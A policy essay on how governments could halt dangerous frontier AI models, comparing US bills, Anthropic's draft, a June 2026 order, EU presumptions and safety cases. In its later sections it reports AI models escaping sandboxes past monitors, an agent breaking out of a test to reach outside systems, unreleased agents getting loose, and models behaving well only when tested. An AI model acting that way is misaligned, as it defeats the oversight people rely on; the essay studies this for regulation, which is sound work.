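No court could review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have ten days to set a schedule but no deadline to rule. The model would stay off the market during the lawsuit unless the judge ordered otherwise. The court could overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or unlawful in some other way. Under that test, a judge asks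 whether the Secretary considered the evidence and explained the decision rationally, so a judge who thought the model was probably safe might still have to uphold the order.

One provision limits the Secretary's discretion. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the kind of risk in question, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. This would make it harder to treat one company's model more harshly than another's. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who published none would have more discretion.

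A regulator has good reason to act before the proof is tested, because nobody could recall the model's weights if the developer published them in the meantime. A mistaken halt would be expensive, but the loss would be limited. If the 10% model would earn its developer $20 billion a year, a mistaken 45-day halt would cost about $2.5 billion in revenue, plus whatever customers lost.

### Anthropic's proposal to put a judge first

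Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on September 29, with no sponsor, an empty findings section, and blanks where some penalties and time limits should be. Anthropic's name does not appear in the text, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then acknowledged it as Anthropic's attempt to put its policy ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices.

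The draft would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House's FRONTIER Act. Both bills set the same level of harm. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

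The Commerce Department would have to petition a single federal court in Washington, which could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's conclusions. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

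The House bill's 45-day period starts when an official is worried, whereas the 45 days in Anthropic's draft start only when a judge is convinced. If a government team and an outside evaluator both thought the 10% model was too dangerous, but the judge found the developer's experts equally credible, the model would remain in use. Such a tie is quite likely, because a judge with no background in machine learning would have to decide whether one team had brought out a model's full abilities or another had given it too much help.

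Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Suppose a halt would cost $2 billion, and leaving the model in use carries a 5% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The halt is worthwhile because it prevents $5 billion in expected harm, but a judge whose instructions mention only the $2 billion might refuse it. Calvin's objection is a little overstated, because the department's whole petition would be about the danger and no judge could ignore it. Still, the draft would give a developer a statutory argument for keeping a dangerous model in use, and apparently give the government no matching argument for halting it.

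Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model. As Hashim explains, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. If so, the law could leave fewer ways to stop dangerous models, even though it is presented as a new power to stop them.

Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Cimino's reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, that the law should guard against its abuse, and that courts should therefore apply "a meaningful standard". He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He based his approach on how US law already handles urgent dangers from workplaces and chemicals.

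Mowshowitz answers that workplace hazards do ordinary amounts of damage, whereas a mistake about frontier AI might be permanent. He adds that even the workplace-safety law lets the Secretary of Labor get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. So Cimino's own comparison supports a faster procedure than critics found in the draft. A judge outside the administration would still make the decision, but could order a short halt on the government's evidence alone, perhaps within a day, and hear the developer soon afterwards.

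### What changed between June and November

Anthropic had been more flexible in June. The Advanced AI Framework from Anthropic (2026) set out a menu of ways to block or deter unsafe models, without choosing among them. In one version, an agency could act when it identified any of four violations:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
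- the evaluator had not had enough time or access;
- the developer's own risk assessment, or the evaluator's, had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. For the first three violations, the government would not have to prove that a model was dangerous. A developer that gave its evaluator two days and a restricted version of the 10% model could lose the right to release its next model for that reason alone. This puts much of the burden of production on the developer, though the agency would still have to open the case.

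The fourth violation also makes the agency's task easier, because the agency would need to show that a qualified evaluator had found a significant risk, but would not have to prove the risk again. By Hashim's account, the October draft would require that second proof. Cimino describes the aim differently, as a petition "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". Both descriptions can be accurate, since the department could submit the evaluator's report and the judge could still give it no special weight.

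One optional safeguard in the June framework would weaken it by barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the evaluator missed a danger that government testers had found, perhaps using classified information, the agency would have no violation to cite. Both the FRONTIER Act and the October draft would let the government rely on its own evidence.

Anthropic also included an option close to the House bill. An agency would normally have to sue, but in cases of imminent catastrophic risk it could impose a provisional remedy, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Nothing in the published accounts of the October draft suggests that this option survived. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after being targeted by "a capricious executive branch". Hashim is inferring the motive, but by then Anthropic had an obvious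 reason to prefer that judges decide.

The promised revisions mostly concern other parts of the draft. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He said it was "probably time" to reconsider the harm thresholds, which the company had copied from California law. He offered to continue discussing the procedure for blocking models but did not promise to change it.

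In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and ways to pace progress at the frontier. Embedded evaluators would help the government learn of a danger sooner. A speed limit could also ease the government's burden of proof if the law defined the limit in terms an evaluator could measure. But someone would still have to prove that a company had exceeded it, and the outline of principles does not assign that burden.

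Anthropic's draft is one alternative to the House bill. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on another, which would let the federal government block unsafe models. That text would also add a duty of care for AI companies.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful to release to the general public. The lawyer Katherine Forrest calls this a first and a wake-up call for many people in government. On June 2, the president signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any licensing requirement for models.

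Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required US approval before foreign nationals could use either one. Anthropic responded by blocking both models for all users, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick and reliable way to tell who was a foreign national.

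The Commerce Department acted on its own initiative, but it imposed a licence requirement. Anthropic could not serve foreign users until officials agreed, so the ban would continue if they did nothing. The government had in effect introduced licensing for one company, less than two weeks after disclaiming a general licensing requirement.

Export control law is meant to govern transfers of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg Government called applying it to the mere use of an AI model unprecedented and reported doubts about whether this was legal. The law contains no test for how dangerous a model's answers must be, and the government did not supply one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the government gave no public explanation. Researchers find ways around the safeguards of most models, so a developer could not tell from the flaw in Fable 5 that Sexton describes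 which flaws were serious enough to justify a shutdown.

The government also did not explain why it lifted the restrictions, so other developers could not learn from the episode what evidence had counted against the models or what had changed officials' minds. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, there was still no statute setting out what evidence a company needed to move from one stage to the next. The administration completed a framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it, so the framework gave developers no standard to meet.

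Commentators who disagree about AI regulation objected to the way the government had acted. The Cato Institute called the justifications questionable, saw too few effective constraints on the officials involved, and urged Congress to pass a law. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, both critics of Anthropic's regulatory strategy, who warned that arbitrary and unexplained orders would lead companies to delay new models. Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to halt a model first and argue later, but he thinks this use of the power damaged relations with allies and made American technology look unreliable.

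The digital-rights group EFF put the order in the context of an older dispute. According to EFF, Anthropic had resisted government demands to use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans, and the government had then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred agencies and contractors from dealing with it. A court blocked those sanctions with a preliminary injunction. A company with this history might understandably suspect that the June order was a reprisal, but the history does not prove it, and nobody can check when an order is issued without stated reasons.

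Under section 8, Lutnick could still have stopped both models on June 12. He would have had to describe the dangerous practices or circumstances, give the preliminary basis for the order and state the conditions for lifting it. Congress would have received the order within three days. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen the evidence. Without a final order, the restriction would have ended by July 27. But the public might have learned little more than it did, because the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

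The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to declare any other such action unenforceable. This appears to rule out a repeat of June, but the protection depends on the ground that officials give. If a future Secretary said that an order was about foreign access to sensitive technology, a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which is harder to prove when the government explains less.

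Anthropic's draft is similarly unclear. Stanciuc reports that it would bar any agency or official other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model, while Cimino said that it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. Both statements can be true only if the draft bars suspensions on particular grounds, as the House bill does, which would leave the export-control route open.

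### Late warnings, missing evidence and arbitrary orders

All these procedures let the developer carry on until someone in government learns of a danger. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period starts when an auditor reaches a conclusion, which may be long after the danger began. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its unreleased agents were doing in July. If an auditor had then taken a week to investigate and the full three days to report, the Secretary would have heard about it more than three weeks after the agents got out. Because the bill covers internal use, the Secretary could have halted it that same day, but most of the damage might already have been done.

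Anthropic's October draft has the same 72-hour deadline for evaluators, according to Stanciuc, and adds the time needed to prepare a petition and persuade a judge. That extra delay matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. A week in court is less serious when customers reach the model only through the developer's servers, because the developer can still withdraw it if the government wins.

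An authority may also know about a model but lack the evidence to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with $4 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own published rules for managing catastrophic risk. It would not have to retain a licensed auditor to judge whether those rules keep the risk acceptable, even though the Secretary could halt its models. The government would rely mainly on the compliance audit, the company's published reports and incident reports, and people willing to speak to officials. Larger companies must give licensed auditors access to unredacted records, but section 8 has no rule that treats a refusal as evidence of danger. The low standard of "adequate evidence" partly makes up for this, but it would also lead the Secretary to halt more models by mistake.

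The lack of evidence is worse in the October draft, which combines a demanding court with weak evaluators. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Mowshowitz points out that this evaluator might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If the evaluator was lenient, the department would have little evidence to show a judge. The June framework handles this better because a poor evaluation would itself be grounds for an agency to act.

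The October draft gives the strongest protection against arbitrary use, and the June export-control order gave the weakest. The FRONTIER Act is in between. It requires the Secretary to give reasons and consult an under secretary responsible for AI security, but the Secretary may ignore the advice. Forty-five days is long enough to do a company serious harm, and a Secretary might get concessions just by threatening an order, which would leave no document to review.

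The main fault of section 8 is the long wait for an outside judge. To act quickly, an official must be able to stop a model before a full hearing, but the same official need not decide the hearing, and courts need not stay out until there is a final order. A better law would keep the immediate provisional order but make it lapse after perhaps two weeks unless a judge reviewed the evidence afresh and agreed to extend it. Anthropic's June framework already contained the core of this idea. Under such a law, the 10% model would come off the market at once. It would return two weeks later if the judge required proof that it more likely than not had the prohibited capability, but would stay off if the statute required only a reasonable belief in a material risk.

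## Presumptions that move the burden from one side to the other

An authority that wants to stop the 10% model has to argue about what the model can do, which is what the evaluators disagree on. It could much more easily prove how much computing power went into training, because the developer's own records show it. Under a rebuttable presumption, once the authority has proved that amount, the developer has the burden of proof on what the model can do.

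The European Union uses presumptions like this to decide which AI models and digital platforms must follow stricter rules. The United States used no such presumption when it designated four financial companies as risky, and by October 2018 none of them was still under the extra supervision that came with designation.

### How much a presumption shifts

Courts use presumptions for facts that are hard to prove directly. If a sender shows that she addressed, stamped and posted a letter, a US court presumes that it arrived. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the default in federal civil cases, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. If the recipient swears that the letter never came, he meets that burden, and the sender must still persuade the court that it arrived. A statute can also shift the burden of persuasion, and the recipient must then convince the court that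 the letter didn't arrive.

The two versions can treat the same AI model differently. Suppose a statute bans models that can build a better successor, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations can do so. Under the weak version, the developer of a model with a 10% probability of having this ability hands over its own tests, which show that the model stalled halfway through the research project. The authority must then prove its case in the ordinary way, and it fails because 10% is too low. A developer that withheld its test results would lose. The weak version therefore gives developers a reason to disclose their evidence, while the authority still bears the risk that the evidence is inconclusive.

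Under the strong version, the developer has to persuade the authority that the model is below the line. This is the licensing rule from the first section. With the 95% standard used there, it would stop the 10% model that gets through under the weak version. The designation rule still applies to models below the trigger, so the trigger determines which of the two regimes covers a model.

### The EU AI Act's two routes to classification

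The EU AI Act singles out general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that are specific to the most capable models. *Article 51* places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in the class by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

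*Article 52*, from the same European Commission edition, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that its model will pass it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, so a developer may notify the Commission before there is a model to examine.

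With the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not well enough substantiated and the developer "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no such risk. The presumption is therefore strong, because the developer loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The guidelines seem to strengthen it further. Under them, the developer bears the burden of producing evidence, and the test is whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52. The guidelines aren't binding, and a developer could ask the EU courts to hold the Commission to the Act's milder wording.

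Developers can submit actual or forecast benchmark scores and details of the model's design and training data, but they cannot rely on safeguards. If a model could help someone design a pathogen but a filter blocks the answers, the European Commission still counts the model as a systemic risk and treats the filter as one way of managing it. This is sensible, since filters fail and anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the filters.

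Sending in arguments does not suspend the developer's duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it must first show the developer a draft decision and let it respond.

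The Commission cannot rely on the presumption for a model below the threshold and must make its own case for designation, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria, which include the size of the model, the quality of its training data and how many people and businesses use it. In its answers to questions about AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive.

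A developer can ask the Commission to reassess an EU designation six months after it is made, and again six months after each refusal. The developer must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. So although the Commission had to justify the designation, the developer has to justify ending it. The designation has no expiry date and stays in force if the Commission does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding.

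Classification adds duties for a model's developer, who may continue to train, use and sell the model while meeting them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. The 10% model would almost certainly be in this class, and Europeans could still buy access to it. To take it off the market, officials would have to use separate enforcement powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these as a fallback for when technical discussions with the developer are not enough.

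### Where the Act stands in late 2026

The Commission's AI Office could not use these enforcement powers until August 2, 2026, although the duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office can now demand information and access to models, impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI this year but did not change any of these dates. The Act will not apply in full until August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

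The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers before the Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. The scientific panel's 60 members had only recently held their first meeting when the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) appeared in early August. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on its own initiative, so nobody yet knows how much evidence it would need.

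The threshold is still 10^25, though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio favored revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut it. Nothing had changed by the following April. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

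A presumption that covers tens of models places little burden on developers if it only triggers testing and reporting, but much more if it triggers a ban. Suppose forty models exceed the threshold and two of them have the prohibited capability. Under the AI Act, the other thirty-eight developers do some unnecessary safety work. Under a ban, they would have to keep lawful products off the market until they had rebutted the presumption. Legislators who copy the EU's presumption into a ban therefore need a more accurate trigger, a fast rebuttal process, or good reason to think that the two dangerous models could do more harm than wrongly blocking the other thirty-eight.

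### How companies fared under the Digital Markets Act

The AI Act's procedure closely resembles that of the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which has produced actual rebuttals. That law puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year;
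- the same platform service in at least three EU countries;
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU, in each of the last three years.

A company that meets the gatekeeper thresholds in the EU's Digital Markets Act has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. In September 2023, the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers, covering 22 of their services. It added Booking in May 2024.

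The Commission accepted some rebuttals at once. It agreed that the email services Gmail and Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways for businesses, although all three met the numerical thresholds. Samsung was not designated a gatekeeper at all. After investigations, the Commission also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's search engine, browser and advertising business, or, in October 2024, X (formerly Twitter). The presumption can therefore be rebutted, at least by a company that can show that few businesses depend on the service in question.

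ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption. It argued that its market value came mainly from China, that TikTok was not part of a wider group of services that could lock users in, and that many TikTok users also used rival networks. The Commission rejected these arguments without a full investigation, and ByteDance sued. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. It accepted that ByteDance's worldwide value, together with TikTok's many European users, reflected an ability to make money from those users. It also noted that TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years of arriving in Europe in 2018. ByteDance appealed.

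ByteDance had given reasons to doubt that TikTok was entrenched, but under the presumption, doubt was not enough. If the Commission had borne the burden of persuasion, those doubts might have prevented a designation, or at least delayed one for a long investigation.

The AI guidelines and the Digital Markets Act both use the word "manifestly", but in different ways. Under the Digital Markets Act, if a company's arguments manifestly call the presumption into question, the Commission can open an investigation, which it tries to finish within five months. The AI Act has no such intermediate stage, so a developer with a plausible but incomplete case that its model is harmless may lose without further investigation.

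The Commission can also designate a platform that does not meet the numerical thresholds. Apple's operating system for iPads had slightly fewer ordinary users than required but eleven times the required number of business users, and the Commission designated it in April 2024 after an investigation of about eight months. That process is a workable backstop for a tablet operating system, but it would be slow for an AI model whose developer was about to publish the weights.

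### Four designations in the United States without a presumption

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Large banks came under stricter supervision automatically once their assets reached $50 billion. For insurers and other non-bank companies, the Council had to decide case by case, by a two-thirds vote, whether a company's distress "could pose a threat" to the country's financial stability. The Council used $50 billion in assets as part of a first screen, but a company caught by the screen only got a closer look, and the Council still had to make the whole case for supervising it more strictly.

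It designated four companies.

| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The Council lifted it after the company had shrunk |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The Council lifted it after the company had sold more than half its assets |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The Council reassessed the company and changed its mind |
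| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal judge struck it down |

MetLife, the largest life insurer in the country, was the only one to sue. Judge Rosemary Collyer found three faults in the designation. The Council had promised in its guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it skipped this step for MetLife and did not acknowledge the change. It assumed that MetLife's failure would badly hurt the firms MetLife owed money to, without estimating their losses or showing how those losses would damage the wider economy. It also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration.

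The second fault matters most for AI. No company like MetLife had failed in conditions like those the Council feared, so the Council had to predict the effects without a precedent. An AI authority would face the same problem in proving that an unreleased model could build its successor and that this would lead to disaster. Under a strong presumption based on assets, MetLife would have had to prove that its failure could *not* threaten the financial system. If the evidence was as thin as the judge thought, MetLife would probably have lost.

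A presumption would not have fixed the other two faults. Any agency that publishes a method and then departs from it without explanation risks losing in court. A statute could tell the agency to ignore costs, but Congress had not clearly done so here. The table also does not show that designation failed each time, since GE Capital became smaller and less dangerous, as the Council wanted. Prudential is the more worrying case, because the company had not shrunk in the same way and the main change was in the Council's membership.

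### When the number stops tracking the danger

The Digital Markets Act uses user numbers and revenue, which are fairly direct measures of what the law is meant to regulate. A platform with 45 million users and 10,000 business customers is probably important to some of those businesses. Training computation is a less direct measure of the danger that an AI law is meant to address. The European Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities.

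The problem also gets worse with time. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, an eighth as much, so a model with that ability would fall far below the EU's threshold. The authority would then have to prove its case about that model without any presumption, and a much smaller company could afford to train it.

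Raising the compute threshold over time makes sense for the AI Act because its test is relative: "high impact" means comparable to the most advanced models of the day. As the best models improve, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations falls behind them, and its developer has a better case for an exemption. But a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen in 2025 can still do so in 2027, even if forty newer models are better at it. If a threshold is meant to catch that ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they allow developers to reach the same ability with less compute. A ban that used the EU's definition along with its threshold would stop covering dangerous models just because better ones had come out.

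Developers can also stay just under the threshold. A company planning to use 1.05 × 10^25 operations could cut the run by 5%, lose hardly any capability and avoid the presumption. Splitting the training into several runs would be less effective, because the Commission adds up all the training that a developer gives the same model. Companies that build on other developers' models have more leeway, because under the Commission's guidelines they take on a developer's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the original computing power. A company could download a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, spend another 9 × 10^24 on improving it, and still not count as its developer.

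A statute could instead use a capability as the trigger, presuming that a model is over the line if, say, it completes half of a standard set of AI research tasks within a week. This would catch an efficient model as readily as a wasteful one, but the triggering fact would no longer be easy to measure. If the developer's staff scored 45% and the outside team, with better tools, scored 70%, the parties would argue about the trigger just as they now argue about the danger. Setting the tools and the time limit in advance would settle most such arguments, but developers would then know exactly what score to stay below on which test.

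Another reply is to let the regulator change the threshold. Article 51 already requires the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. This is quicker than passing a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. Even so, Bertuzzi's reports show that the Commission had still not committed to a change more than eight months after France and Germany were known to be pressing for one. Changing the threshold also makes planning harder for developers, since the Commission could lower it during a training run that would otherwise have stayed below it.

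When officials can change a threshold, companies lobby them, usually to raise it. In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for automatically applying stricter rules to American banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed five years later under the lighter rules. Keeping the old threshold might not have saved it, because its supervisors had also been slow to act on problems they knew about.

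For a ban, it would be better to use computing power only to decide who must be tested, much as the FRONTIER Act uses 10^26 operations to decide which models the Secretary can act against. The presumption of danger would then depend on the test result. The developer of the 10% model would have to let an outside team run the standard tasks on it. If the model passed the trigger, the developer would have to explain why the result was misleading before releasing it. The authority would still need the power to designate models trained with less computing power, and it should expect to have to prove its case for those, much as the Council had to against MetLife.

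## What evidence developers and regulators can produce

If a presumption of danger depends on a test result, it matters how much a test can prove. A single success proves that a model can build a better successor, but proving that it can't would require ruling out every prompt, tool and amount of computing time that anyone might ever give it.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Suppose a developer gives its model the same research project 300 times, and the model fails every time. A model that succeeded in 1% of attempts would have only about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* straight failures is 3/*n*. The true rate could still be 0.5%, which would produce about 5,000 successes if the developer then made a million attempts. The limit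 also holds only for the conditions of the test, so the developer learns little about what the model could do with better tools.

Under designation, the authority must show that a model is dangerous, and one verified demonstration of a dangerous capability is enough to stop it. But the authority may have little access or skill with which to produce that demonstration, and the developer may proceed until it does, however little testing anyone has done. Licensing requires the developer to show that the model is safe, which no finite number of tests can prove, so the developer will always have to extrapolate from tested conditions to untested ones.

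Successes need checking too, because models sometimes cheat, though checking a single success is a finite task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once ran a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and it set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI uses a monitoring program to look for cheating, but treats the rates it detects as lower bounds.

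The asymmetry weakens when the line between safe and dangerous systems is a matter of degree, as in a ban on systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research. METR spent 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If a law drew the line at doubling the pace, neither Anthropic nor the government could prove much with this evidence. It would be close to evenly balanced, and the burden of persuasion exists to decide such cases.

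### How a safety case works

Tests alone cannot establish the absence of danger, so a developer has to include them as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The case starts from a main claim, for example that a model will not cause a catastrophe when the company's own staff use it. The developer divides this into smaller claims that together imply it, and supports each with its own evidence. A reviewer can then object that specific evidence is weak, or that the main claim could be false even if all the smaller ones are true.

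Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight numbered claims in its section on misaligned models, which are models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The third claim is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training of the models being assessed, and tests of their behavior. Each sub-claim rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

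Several moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four checks has a one-in-five chance of missing a problem. If the checks are independent, the chance that all four miss it is one in 625. If a single cause could defeat them all, such as a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, the chance stays close to one in five. A licensing authority would have to examine whether the checks share such a cause before accepting a strong conclusion.

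Developers can argue that a model is incapable of the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would not try.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* shows how to argue that a model is incapable of successfully deceiving its developer. The researchers tested whether models could work out what setting they were in and reason their way around oversight, both of which such deception would require. A model that fails these tests very likely could not succeed, and the researchers made this case for the Gemini models of the time. The argument does not depend on knowing the model's goals, but it stops working once models pass the tests.

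A developer can concede that its model is capable and argue that its safeguards are sufficient. AISI's recent experiments on sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what a model can reach, show how quickly such an argument can weaken. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports results from the least protected simulated sandbox, where a monitor checked the model's actions but did not read its reasoning. A pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2, with its protections switched off, escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

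Safeguards can also fail without the developer noticing. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, and as a result revised its earlier rating of chemical and biological risk upward (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

The argument that a model would not try to cause harm relies on how its developer trained it and how it has behaved so far. This argument is the hardest to support because it depends on behavior in tests being a good predictor of behavior elsewhere.

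Legislators decide which of these arguments count when they define what is too dangerous. If the law forbids a *capability*, the developer must show that the model lacks it, and even excellent safeguards and good behavior are irrelevant. If the law forbids an unacceptable *risk*, the developer can use all three arguments, but the authority then has to judge far more than test results.

### A safety case about automated AI research

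Suppose the developer of the 10% model needs a licence under a law that forbids models able to build a better successor without human help. A short safety case might run:

1. Building a better successor is at least as hard as completing the test project.
2. In the developer's tests, the model stalled halfway through the project.
3. **Most likely to fail:** better prompts, better tools or more time would not get the model to the end.
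4. The model therefore cannot build a better successor.

The third step is to infer that the model cannot do something because it did not do it. That inference has already failed in this example, because the outside team got the model to complete most of the project.

Anthropic had trouble with the same step in February 2026, when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the crucial question, which was whether modest improvements in tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 45% and at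 0.1% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not have met a 95% standard.

Five employees first gave higher answers. Anthropic questioned them again and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But the company had counted one missing response as negative, according to the summary of the original review by METR (2026). METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

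METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating a key field of research. A licensing authority could not rely on public use, because the public would not have the model until the authority had decided. Licensing would therefore require the strongest evidence when one of the best sources of it was not yet available. Releasing a model to a small group of customers first would provide some of the missing evidence.

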